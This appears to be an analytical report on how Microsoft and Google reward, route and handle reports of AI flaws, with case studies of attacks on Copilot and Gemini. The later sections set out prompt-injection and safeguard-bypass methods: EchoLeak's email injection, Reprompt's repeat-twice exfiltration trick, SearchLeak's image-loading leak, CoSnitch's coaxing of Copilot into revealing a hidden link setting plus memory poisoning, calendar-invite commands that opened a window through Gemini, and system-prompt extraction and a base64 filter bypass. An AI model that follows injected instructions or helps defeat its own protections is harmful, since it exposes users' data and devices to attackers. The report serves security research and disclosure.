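The consumer bounty covers only flaws that researchers test with a personal account, so it wouldn't cover the theft of Ana's salary figures, which are in a work account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams, had its own bounty only from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Microsoft restricted that bounty to participants in a live hacking event and paid only for Critical and Important flaws.

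The maximum award was again $30,000, but reports of data leaks earned less than in the consumer program. A high-quality report of a zero-click leak, classed as information disclosure, earned up to $8,000, compared with $12,000 for consumer Copilot. A one-click leak earned up to $4,000 rather than $6,000. This is surprising, because a company's mail and files are often more sensitive than someone's personal chats.

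The exclusions were similar, but Microsoft dropped the referral to OpenAI and added an exclusion for flaws in user-built agents that result from insecure design or implementation. If Ana's employer built an agent that sent any document to anyone who asked, the employer would have to fix it, and a researcher who found the flaw would earn nothing from this bounty.

Participants also had to report the flaw twice. They clicked the thumbs-down button under Copilot's answer, typed "MSRC report" and the conversation ID into the feedback form, and then included the same ID in their bounty report. Google could use the same procedure to reward jailbreaks without losing the technical details that its feedback tools record.

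Before 17 February and after 18 March, Microsoft 365 Copilot had no dedicated bounty, but researchers could still be paid for reporting flaws in it. Microsoft says it reviews every submission for eligibility and passes it to the appropriate program. For example, flaws in the surrounding Microsoft 365 applications go to a separate bounty. Since December 2025, the default policy has also made a flaw that would let an attacker steal Ana's figures eligible if it is rated Critical, even if no individual program covers it.

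A flaw rated Important, such as one that allows theft with one click, is less certain to earn an award outside the event. It has to fit another program or qualify under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, the fallback for reports that an individual program rejects as out of scope. Before December 2025, a flaw rated Critical was in much the same position.

One case suggests that Microsoft can pay much more for an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot than the dedicated table indicates. Microsoft paid $48,000 for a flaw that the data security company Rubrik reported in February 2026, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. When a victim uploaded a document containing hidden instructions, Copilot followed them and broke out of the isolated environment where it runs code. The attacker could then instruct the victim's Copilot, for example,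 to write out every document that contained a password.

The flaw behind the prompt injection was in software that Microsoft's Azure cloud uses to run programs in isolation, and it let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Microsoft may therefore have paid under its Azure bounty, or added an event bonus. Rubrik's researchers had found an ordinary software flaw, which Microsoft could repair without changing the model.

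### Zero Day Quest

The live hacking event was part of Zero Day Quest, an annual competition that Microsoft began in November 2024. It starts with a research challenge open to everyone and ends with an invitation-only event at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

Microsoft offered bonuses for AI flaws at the first live event, which ran from 3 March to 3 April 2025. It doubled the award for a prompt injection that stole a user's data without any action by the user, and added 50% for most other Copilot flaws. Only Critical and Important flaws qualified for the bonuses. Microsoft kept the exclusions from its ordinary Copilot bounty, so a jailbreak still earned nothing.

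Microsoft also offered $50,000 to the first researcher who could use a personal test account to read the Copilot conversation history of a user Microsoft had chosen. The challenge lasted just over a week. Like OpenAI's jailbreak contest, it had a fixed target and a prize for the first success, but it tested whether one account could access another's data.

The second competition's open challenge ran from 4 August to 4 October 2025. During it, Microsoft (2025) offered a 50% bonus for Critical flaws and certain high-impact attacks, including those on Copilot. A high-quality report of Ben's zero-click leak would have earned $18,000 instead of $12,000.

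Microsoft then invited up to 45 researchers to the 2026 live event. They qualified either by earning the most money in the open challenge, or by having submitted more than one valid report and received an award for a Critical or high-impact cloud or AI flaw in the previous year. Both routes depended on bounty awards, so someone who specialized in jailbreaks could hardly qualify.

The event's rules also made it difficult to demonstrate inferential information disclosure, a type of flaw that Microsoft pays for. This type includes extracting training data and model weights, but the rules prohibited both, along with any other access to Microsoft's data, without explicit permission. A researcher who copied an entire model to prove that it was possible could have been disqualified, so it was safer to demonstrate a small part of the attack or ask for permission first.

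### What Microsoft has paid

Microsoft pays more in total bounties than Google, and its payments have reached a record in each of the last two years. It paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year ending in June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That averages about $7,900 per report. It had paid $17 million the year before (Microsoft, 2025).

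| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| All Microsoft bounties | $17 million | Over $20 million |
| Researchers paid | 344 | 562 |
| Zero Day Quest awards | Over $1.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Zero Day Quest reports | Over 600 | Nearly 700 |

The average researcher earned about $36,000, down from $49,000, because the number of recipients grew faster than the total. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that the default policy led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards that Microsoft wouldn't previously have paid. Those awards made up about 4% of the year's total and only about a quarter of the $3 million increase.

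Zero Day Quest paid an average of roughly $3,300 per report in 2026, up from $2,700. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found more than 80 high-impact cloud and AI flaws, about one for every nine reports. Microsoft had offered up to $5 million and awarded less than half of it.

Microsoft did not give a separate figure for AI when it published its 2025 total, and press reports on the 2026 total don't include one either. The Zero Day Quest figures combine Copilot with Azure and other cloud products, so Microsoft's spending on AI flaws can't be compared with Google's $890,000. Microsoft's maximum awards indicate that it ranks AI flaws below some other kinds. The highest standard award for Copilot is $30,000, while ITPro gives limits of $100,000 for a single cloud flaw and $250,000 for one in software that runs on customers' own machines.

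## Where unpaid reports of harmful content go

Neither Google nor Microsoft would pay for a prompt that gets a chatbot to give detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, even if it worked about nine times out of ten. Both would still want to know about it. Google would send the finder to the feedback buttons inside Gemini, while Microsoft would let them file a report with MSRC.

### Google's buttons and forms

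According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Clara can report a Gemini answer by signing in and clicking "Bad response" below it. She can then choose a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a written explanation and any files she uploaded before the answer. With a school account, or a work account that has Gemini Advanced, she couldn't add comments or files, so Google would see one bad answer without her explanation that the same prompt works nine times out of ten.

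Gemini's help menu also has a "Report a problem" form, which accepts a screenshot. A separate option lets users report an answer for legal reasons. In Workspace applications, Google provides another form for reporting abuse such as spam, fraud and illegal content.

The feedback button automatically sends the conversation along with the complaint, including uploaded files and any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. The Workspace form attaches the prompts, the answer and any emails or documents Gemini used as context. In-product feedback also records the model version, which Google needs to diagnose the model's behavior and which Clara might not know. But if she tested the prompt in an account connected to her email, she might send Google's reviewers some of her private messages.

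Specially trained teams review the feedback, and Google uses it to improve its products and machine-learning technology, including its ability to detect unsafe requests. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's Google account. This protects Clara's privacy, but it would also make it harder for Google to tell her what happened to her report. Google doesn't mention a reply, a case number or a way to check progress in its instructions.

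For example, *Critical Security Vulnerability in Gemini Models Allowing Complete Bypass of Restrictions*, a post on Google Cloud's community forum, describes a user's attempt to report a jailbreak through Google's bug hunters site. Google replied that the issue might be out of scope and recommended product feedback. The user sent a detailed report that way and had received no answer by the time of the post. The user then asked for attention in public but withheld the prompt, which a less careful researcher might have published. The account is unverified, and a single case can't show how often Google replies.

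### Google's exception for research

Clara may have broken Google's rules just by finding the prompt. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids users from getting around safety filters, for example by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". It also forbids generating instructions for making illegal substances. But Google says it "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

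In its first-year review of AI bounties, Google said these exceptions allowed journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons, but it still encouraged them to send detailed reports to its bug hunters site first. In October 2025, Google reversed that advice for jailbreaks, asking researchers to report them "via in-product feedback, and not through the VRP", as quoted by TechRadar.

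The exception gives her limited protection because Google decides whether to grant it, and the policy has no procedure for advance approval. Google announced the wording on exceptions in *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which said the update did not change how the company enforced its policies.

The help-center version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains how Google enforces the policy. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, including attempts to circumvent safety protections. It notifies users of confirmed violations, and if they violate the policy repeatedly, it can restrict their use of generative AI or their whole Google account. Clara has to run her prompt many times to establish that it works nine times out of ten, and those runs could look like a series of violations. Google doesn't mention the research exception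 there, but it lets users appeal restrictions. Clara might therefore lose access to her account before she can argue that she was doing research.

The exception also applies only to Google's own usage policy. It contains no promise not to sue her and no statement that her testing is authorized under computer misuse laws.

### Filing with Microsoft as "AI derived harm"

In 2023, Microsoft directed researchers with findings like Clara's to its products' feedback channels, as Google does now. By May 2026, Microsoft was also accepting content issues through the MSRC Researcher Portal, where the reporter selects "AI derived harm" under "Security Impact". Clara would use the same portal as someone reporting stolen email, and she could include the conversation ID, as in a bounty report.

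She should also receive a confirmation email, and the review typically takes two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*. An older Microsoft FAQ gives 14 business days, which is nearly three weeks. Both estimates are for security vulnerabilities, and a content report could take longer if Microsoft needs a chemist to judge it.

If Clara disagrees with the decision, she can ask Microsoft for one re-review. She must ask within 30 days and include a written explanation. Microsoft lists severity, eligibility and bounty amount as examples of decisions she could challenge. Presumably she could also challenge a decision that her report was out of scope for investigation.

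### Which content Microsoft investigates

Microsoft lists 11 categories of harmful content, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm, incitement to violence, unequal treatment of demographic groups and offensive language. It gives none of them a severity rating, but some have conditions a report must meet to fit. False information, for instance, must involve an intent to deceive or manipulate the public, which would seem to exclude an ordinary hallucination, such as a wrong date for a battle.

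For CBRN content, the answer must contain harmful information that is "not readily available publicly". Clara would have to explain why a determined amateur couldn't find the same instructions in a library or online. As a chemist, she may be able to do this and to judge whether the instructions would work. Many skilled jailbreakers couldn't do either. The condition keeps MSRC from spending time on textbook facts, but it also means a good report may contain information that is dangerous to write down and send.

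If the instructions are already public, Clara could try the category for malicious uses instead. It covers content or capabilities that significantly reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed for harmful, unlawful or unethical activities. Microsoft is particularly concerned about information or tools that are not widely available, but it doesn't require reports to involve them. For example, Copilot might collect details from 20 published papers, correct the mistakes and turn them into a plan that a beginner could follow. This would remove much of the work even though each detail was public. A telephone script for defrauding pensioners might qualify for the same reason, though it would save less effort.

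Microsoft also considers the depth of the answer, the availability of the information and the nature of the user's interaction with the model. A full procedure with quantities should therefore count for more than a paragraph of general chemistry. How Microsoft weighs the interaction is less clear. It might treat an answer to a short, ordinary question as more serious than one that took 40 messages of careful persuasion, because more people could get it by accident, but someone intent on building a weapon could easily send 40 messages.

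MSRC does not accept reports of material that depicts, promotes or facilitates child sexual exploitation or abuse. Microsoft directs reporters to the product's reporting features or to a separate service, Report a Concern. Microsoft doesn't explain the exception, but a likely reason is that possessing or sending such images is a crime in many countries. MSRC normally asks for evidence and steps to reproduce a problem, which a researcher could not lawfully provide in these cases.

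### Credit without payment

Microsoft may give Clara public credit. The AI safety list in its *Acknowledgements* names people and companies that privately disclosed a problem and worked with Microsoft to fix it. In November 2025, the list had one entry, dated 31 January 2025, for David Noever of PeopleTec. It gave the reason only as "AI Safety", so other researchers could not tell from it what he had found or what kind of report might earn the same credit.

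The list's introduction describes the problems as security vulnerabilities, but Microsoft doesn't classify harmful content that way, so it is unclear whether a typical jailbreak would qualify. Microsoft also says that researchers whose reports don't qualify for a bounty may still receive recognition points and public acknowledgement for contributing to fixes. Clara might not receive either, because safety training might reduce her prompt's success rate to one in 50 without stopping it completely, and Microsoft doesn't say whether that would count as a fix.

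### Whether the safe harbor covers a jailbreak

Under its legal safe harbor, Microsoft says it will not sue researchers or report them to law enforcement for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms. It treats research that follows those terms as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It also waives its site policies where they would prevent research the bounty program allows.

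These promises belong to the bounty program, which excludes content issues, so on a narrow reading the safe harbor does not protect someone who tests Copilot only for harmful answers. But the program covers Copilot, and Microsoft, in its rules for security testing, encourages people to test AI models "by attempting to bypass restrictions or prompts". The safe harbor should therefore cover Clara's attempt to jailbreak Copilot, since it would be strange for Microsoft to encourage such testing and then treat it as unauthorized.

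Other Microsoft documents make this less certain. Copilot's terms of use forbid "jailbreaking" and "prompt-based manipulation", and a more general Microsoft policy lists attempting to jailbreak an AI system as an example of prohibited conduct. The security testing rules leave the terms of each service in force, so Clara would need the safe harbor to override them. Microsoft alone decides whether a violation was in good faith, but it gives significant weight to whether the researcher asked first. Clara would be safer if she wrote to MSRC before testing.

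Microsoft also prohibits any use of a vulnerability beyond an initial proof of concept. If that rule applies to jailbreaks, Clara could show that her prompt works for one weapon but might break the rules by trying it on 50 others. Microsoft would learn much more about how serious the weakness is from the larger test. Microsoft also cannot make promises for another company, such as OpenAI, whose models Copilot uses.

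Filing a report may restrict what a researcher can publish. Under Microsoft's confidentiality rule, she would have to wait for a fix, which could take a long time for a jailbreak. Microsoft wrote the rule for vulnerabilities, though, so it may not apply to content reports. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication but says "we buy bugs, not silence". A researcher who used Gemini's feedback button would have no case manager to notify.

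| | Google's in-product feedback | Microsoft's "AI derived harm" report |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | None | None |
| Credit | None mentioned | Possible acknowledgement and recognition points |
| Reply | None promised | Confirmation email, followed by an assessment |
| Tracking | No case number mentioned | A case in the researcher portal |
| Challenge to a decision | None mentioned for reports | One re-review, requested within 30 days |
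| Legal cover | A discretionary exception to Google's usage policy | A safe harbor that probably covers jailbreak testing, with some conflicting terms |

### Many small reports and a few difficult ones

Neither company appears to publish how many content reports it receives or how many lead to a change. The total in Google's first-year review covers only its reward program, and Microsoft's annual totals cover only reports eligible for a bounty. Public figures therefore don't show whether the tracked route produces more fixes than the buttons do.

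A feedback button lets a parent who sees Gemini encouraging a teenager to self-harm report it in a few seconds, without knowing what a proof of concept is, and the report will contain the exact conversation. Google can use thousands of answers marked "Offensive / Unsafe" as examples for improving its filters. Most people who click the button probably don't expect a personal reply.

Clara puts much more work into her report than someone who clicks once, but she gets no more in return from Google's system. Without a case number, she can't easily prove that she was the first to report the prompt. To find out whether Google has fixed the problem, she has to run the prompt again and risk another violation. She also can't tell whether Google rejected her report or never noticed it. Even without payment, a reply would give her some reason to report the next prompt. Microsoft's route is better in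 this respect, but her skilled work would still be unpaid.

Microsoft says in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many of the most dangerous failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully replicate. It therefore created the External Red Team Alliance, which has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Microsoft is also building a network of outside specialists to help its red team test particular subjects.

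Like the grants Google promised, the gifts don't depend on what the researchers find, but they go to labs Microsoft has chosen in advance. If Clara worked elsewhere and wasn't part of the specialist network, she still wouldn't be paid for reporting her prompt.

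## Attacks on Copilot and Gemini that counted as vulnerabilities

Between January 2025 and August 2026, Microsoft and Google fixed the vulnerabilities behind several attacks in which an outsider used a person's AI assistant against them. Microsoft rated three of the Copilot attacks Critical. Google gave high priority to attacks on Gemini that began with a calendar invitation and could open a window in the victim's home. All of the attacks depended on a model following instructions it should have ignored, and in two of them the researchers also had to get Copilot past a refusal. But other parts of each attack gave the attacker access to a victim.

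### EchoLeak: one email and no clicks

In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, told Microsoft about an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that started with a single email. Copilot answers workplace questions by searching the user's mail and files and adding relevant material to the prompt, so a stranger's email can end up in the same prompt as confidential documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could then extract any data in Copilot's context without relying on any specific user behavior.

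The attack that Aim named EchoLeak closely resembles the theft of Ana's salary figures, but it also had to get past two defenses. Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, describes how the attack evaded the classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injected instructions. The attack also got around link redaction, which is supposed to remove dangerous links from Copilot's answers.

Willison (2025) had already seen this kind of theft, which sends private data out inside a web address, in a dozen products. He argues that such attacks are possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

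Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, which is consistent with its severity scale for a theft that needs no action by the victim. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists its number in the public vulnerability catalog, CVE-2025-32711, and its CVSS score, 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft finalized a patch in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to install anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said that no attacker had used the flaw to access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

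It is unknown whether Aim received a bounty. Microsoft 365 Copilot had no dedicated program at the time, so any award would have come from another program or Microsoft's fallback policy.

### Links that carry a prompt

Many AI products support web links that fill the assistant's input box with a question when clicked. The data security company Varonis used this feature in three attacks on Copilot that it published in 2026. In each, the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot runs the attacker's text as if the victim had typed it.

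These attacks have features of both direct and indirect prompt injection. The instruction arrives in the user's own prompt, as in a direct injection, but an outsider wrote it and the user is the victim.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which had two safeguards against sending data to a stranger's server. It usually refused to fetch a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before fetching it. The researchers overcame the refusal with misleading wording and a plea for help, much as a jailbreaker might. They got around the second safeguard by having Copilot make every request twice, because the safeguard applied only to the first request.

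Once the link had started the exchange, the attacker's server could send Copilot new instructions in response to each answer. The theft continued even if the victim closed the tab. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis does not mention a CVE number, severity rating, report date or bounty for Reprompt.

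Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis later found that a similar link worked in its Enterprise Search feature, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes a chain of three weaknesses:

- Copilot treated the text in a search link as instructions to follow, as well as something to search for.
- Microsoft converted any web code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only once an answer was complete. The browser had already started loading an image while the answer was still appearing.
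- Microsoft restricted the sites from which the page could load images, but it allowed Bing, and one of Bing's image features would contact any address it received. Bing therefore passed the stolen data on to the attacker's server.

Varonis showed that the attack could steal the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain one-time login codes, which could help the attacker get into the victim's other accounts. An attacker could use the same method to steal the contents of emails, meeting details and company files, including salary information.

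Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft rated it Critical even though the victim had to click, and gave it a CVSS score of 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The click may explain the difference, because under the CVSS formula Microsoft's score would rise to 7.5 if the attack needed no action by the victim.

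Varonis does not say when it reported SearchLeak or whether Microsoft paid for the report. If Varonis reported it after Microsoft widened its bounty rules in December 2025, the Critical rating should have made it eligible for a bounty.

### CoSnitch: questioning Copilot about its defenses

For the third attack, on consumer Copilot, Varonis needed a new way to make a link run a prompt. In Reprompt, the prompt had run as soon as the page loaded, but Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that only filled in the input box, leaving the user to press Enter. This suggests that Microsoft had changed how the links worked, though neither company says so.

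The researchers asked Copilot how a link could run a prompt automatically, and it replied that this was impossible. They asked why, then asked natural follow-up questions about the structure of links and what happens when a page opens with text already in the box. Copilot kept refusing but gave technical reasons each time. In one answer, it named an undocumented link setting, described what the setting used to do and listed the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the prompt ran without anyone pressing Enter.

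This was a jailbreak in a loose sense, since persistent questioning got Copilot to reveal how to defeat one of its own protections. But a transcript of the conversation would almost certainly not have earned a bounty, because only the researchers saw the answers and Microsoft does not count even a leaked system prompt as a vulnerability. The proof was the working link. A transcript alone would not have proved much, because a model can invent a plausible setting just as it can invent a list of files on a server.

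The victim also had to click the link while signed in to Copilot, so that the attacker's prompt ran with the victim's permissions. The attacker could reach the victim's email only if the victim had connected an account such as Gmail to Copilot. Copilot can fetch web pages to summarize them, so the prompt got the stolen data out by making Copilot put it into a web address and fetch that address. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text.

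The researchers also found a way to tamper with Copilot's long-term memory. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save a false instruction. The instruction influenced later conversations, even after a password change, until the user found and deleted it. In one example, Copilot told the user that a known software flaw posed no risk. Google would probably classify this as context manipulation. Microsoft treats a slanted answer by itself as a content issue, but here the attacker had also altered the victim's saved data.

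Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. In its advisory for CVE-2026-24301, Microsoft rated the flaw Critical and scored it 8.8. Its assessment differs from the one for SearchLeak only in that it counted serious damage to the system's integrity and availability as well as the loss of confidential data. The tampering with memory may explain the damage to integrity, but it is less clear why Microsoft thought availability was at risk.

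The advisory credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft. They may have found the same flaw independently or reported different parts of it, but Microsoft grouped their findings under one CVE number.

It is unknown whether Microsoft paid for CoSnitch. Its rules would have allowed it to pay an outsider even if one of its own employees had found the flaw first.

### Calendar invitations that controlled a home

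Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe the best-documented attack on Gemini in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation and sent it to one of their own accounts, which stood in for a victim's. A real attacker would need only the victim's email address, although some calendar settings keep strangers' invitations off the calendar until the user responds. The attack began when the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events and Gemini read the title.

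Google had designed Gemini to limit the damage from this sort of attack. A central model handles the conversation and calls on separate agents for the calendar, email and smart-home devices. The agents can't call one another, so the calendar agent couldn't get the smart-home agent to open a window. But it passed the text of the invitation to the central model, including instructions to be carried out after an ordinary reply such as "thanks". When the victim replied, the central model called on the smart-home agent, which opened a window or turned on a boiler.

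Other versions deleted a meeting or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. One opened a web page that revealed the victim's approximate location, and another sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android. The victim didn't have to click a link, but had to ask about their calendar and, in many versions, reply to the answer. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because people do these things every day.

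"Invitation Is All You Need" lists 14 attacks, but it treats phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks it demonstrated, and relies on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger for disinformation. It rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, although its list puts ten of the 14, or 71%, in that range. The ratings come from the researchers' own scoring system, but the videos of the smart-home attacks are strong evidence that those attacks worked.

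Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, and met with them on 6 March. By 13 June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) listed calendar invites among the places where attackers can hide instructions. Google sent a statement for the paper on 26 June, thanking the researchers and saying it had started a "focused, high-priority effort" to speed up its defenses. It also described the attacks as "theoretical", although they had turned on a real boiler.

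Google's statement includes no severity rating or CVE number, and neither Google nor the researchers mention a bounty in the paper. Google credits its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, although AI reports still came under the abuse rules in February 2025. Under the later program, making Gemini open a victim's window would be a rogue action, the category with the highest rewards.

Google accepted the report even though it did not perfectly match the 2023 criteria, which covered injections that the victim could not see. Anyone who looked at the calendar could presumably have read at least part of the invitation's title.

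In one attack in the paper, the invitation made Google Assistant read abusive remarks aloud to the victim, but it did not steal data or control anything. Google might have classified this as a content issue if it had been the researchers' only finding. In its statement, Google mentioned the misuse of tools, data theft and unauthorized control of apps and devices, but not the abusive speech.

### What the companies changed

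Google disclosed much more about its fixes than Microsoft did. Even so, all five attacks depended on something outside the model that an engineer could identify:

| Attack | Reported | Fixed | Weak point outside the model | Disclosed fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | A gap in link redaction | No details |
| Gemini invitations | 22 February 2025 | By late June 2025 | Actions that needed no confirmation; unsafe links | Confirmations, link checks, better detection of injections |
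| Reprompt | Date not given | January 2026 | A data check that covered only the first request | No details |
| SearchLeak | Date not given | By 4 June 2026 | Late conversion of web code; an image feature in Bing | No details |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | A hidden link setting; web requests carrying private data | A change on Microsoft's servers |

Two of Google's changes limited what Gemini could do after an injection succeeded. Google required user approval for more sensitive operations, including controlling devices, and improved the removal of suspicious links. To stop injections from succeeding, Google also added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions and improved Gemini's defenses against hostile instructions in the content it reads. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses in the model.

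Google tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, but did not say which change stopped which attack. A confirmation request is the most dependable defense against the smart-home attacks, provided that ordinary software enforces it so the model cannot skip it. The window then stays shut even if the model follows the invitation's instructions, although a user who approves requests without reading them could still allow the attack.

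Nassi and colleagues estimated that their proposed set of defenses would reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but they did not test the set against new attacks. The estimate assumes that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defenses and several months of preparation. Reprompt is a reason to doubt that assumption, since an instruction to do everything twice was enough to defeat one of Copilot's safeguards.

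Microsoft described SearchLeak and CoSnitch as "fully mitigated" without explaining how. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* adds only that Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers. The company may have changed the model, the surrounding software or both. But it could have stopped SearchLeak without changing the model, because according to Varonis the attack required all three weaknesses. Microsoft could have either converted the web code before the browser could load it or prevented Bing's image feature from contacting the attacker's address.

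CoSnitch shows most clearly that a jailbreak can matter less than the steps that follow it. Microsoft could have trained Copilot not to discuss the hidden setting, but a researcher might have found another way to ask, and anyone who already knew about the setting could still have used it. Disabling the setting would fix this part of the attack chain, even if researchers could still get Copilot to describe it.

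These cases support the argument that the flaws in injection reports are easier to fix than jailbreaks, but they also show its limits. Link redaction, the check on outgoing data and the restriction on images were all defenses outside the model, and all three failed. Each failure had a specific cause that engineers could find and correct. When a jailbreak succeeds, engineers often can't find a comparable mistake.

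Closing one attack route also left others open. Varonis was surprised that a link could still run a prompt in Microsoft's enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger guardrails than the consumer version. Google writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

Some prompt injections do harm without using a route that the vendor could block. Requiring approval before Gemini opens a window doesn't prevent an invitation from making it insult its user, because the harm is in the words, as it is with a jailbreak.

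## Reports that Microsoft and Google declined

On 6 January 2026, the security news site BleepingComputer published *Are Copilot prompt injection flaws vulnerabilities or AI limits?*, an article about findings from the cybersecurity engineer John Russell, which Microsoft had refused to treat as vulnerabilities. A week later, Microsoft patched Reprompt, a Copilot vulnerability that Varonis had reported the previous August, according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026).

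Russell's methods were about as simple as Reprompt's trick of telling Copilot to do everything twice. But Reprompt stole a victim's data, and Microsoft saw no sign that Russell's methods affected anyone except the person using them.

### Russell's findings

The security company TecnetOne describes the findings as follows:

- Direct and indirect prompt injection could make Copilot reveal its system prompt.
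- A user could get around Copilot's ban on certain file types by converting a file to base64. Copilot accepted the resulting text, and the user could then rebuild the original file inside the session.
- A user could run commands in the sandbox, the isolated Linux environment where Copilot runs code.

Russell counted four issues, probably by treating direct and indirect injection separately. Microsoft closed the cases and, according to HackingPassion, said that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

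Other researchers were divided over the findings. According to Mynavi News, which summarized the BleepingComputer article, one agreed with Russell that the file bypass was a vulnerability. Another had seen a Word document with hidden instructions make Copilot behave erratically and crash. Skeptics replied that language models still can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so such behavior is a limit of the technology. An intermediate view was that the findings were real flaws caused by poor input checking, but that raising them one at a time was unhelpful.

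Russell's best evidence against the skeptics was that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, which makes it hard for Microsoft to attribute Copilot's behavior to the nature of language models. But the comparison shows only that Copilot could be stricter, not that its leniency hurts anyone. Claude's refusals may also be less reliable than they seem, since rewording a request can sometimes get a different answer.

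Microsoft told BleepingComputer that it had assessed the reports against its published criteria and found them out of scope. It said the reason for such a decision could be that no one had crossed a security boundary, that the effect stayed within the reporter's own environment, or that the attacker obtained only low-privilege information that Microsoft doesn't count as a vulnerability. It did not say which reasons applied to which of Russell's findings.

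### What the published rules settle

Microsoft's rules clearly exclude the system prompt finding and make no exception for prompts obtained by indirect injection, so Russell could have disputed the rule itself but not how Microsoft applied it.

0DIN, which runs its own AI bounty program, sees more risk in a leaked prompt and describes prompt extraction as a breach of confidentiality that could expose an organization's strategy or proprietary methods. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is closer to Microsoft's position. According to TecnetOne, OWASP considers a leak dangerous if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the developer relies on it to enforce security.

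A leaked prompt can also help a researcher find other flaws. Johann Rehberger regularly checks chatbots' system prompts for changes because they reveal new features that may need testing. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Generated Images Accessible Without Authentication*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a change to Copilot's search tools caught his attention. He then found that people could open images made by Copilot without logging in, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. An attacker could have followed the same clue. Still, the image flaw was a better thing to report than the leaked prompt, because a company can repair missing access control more reliably than it can stop a model from repeating its instructions.

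The rules are less clear on the file bypass. Microsoft's Copilot bounty lists "improper input validation" among the types of flaw it pays for, with awards of up to $8,000 at the time. A researcher therefore had some reason to expect money for getting a banned file past a filter. But the flaw also had to be at least Moderate in severity and demonstrably affect customers' security. To judge that, Microsoft had to consider what the restriction was for.

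If Copilot bans a type of file because opening one could compromise the server, the bypass defeats a security control, and a researcher who showed the rebuilt file doing damage would have a strong case. If Copilot bans the file only because it can't display the format properly, the bypass is harmless. An employer might also rely on the ban to keep certain company files out of Copilot, and the bypass would then harm the employer. TecnetOne describes the ban only as a security measure and mentions no damage from the bypass. On that evidence, Microsoft's decision was defensible, but it depended more on judgment than on any published rule.

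The sandbox finding also required some judgment, because the bounty's rules don't specify how much control inside the sandbox is too much. Copilot has a sandbox so that it can run code safely, and running commands there is not in itself a break-in. The bounty also excludes minor details about Microsoft's servers, such as their names and IP addresses, which are among the first things someone exploring a sandbox might find.

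Microsoft had already fixed one flaw of this kind, which the Dutch company Eye Security found in April 2025. The flaw let attackers run commands at the system level in the Python sandbox of Copilot's enterprise version, according to Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025). The fix suggests Microsoft will act if commands give a user more power than the sandbox is meant to allow. Microsoft said Russell's findings did not give users this extra power.

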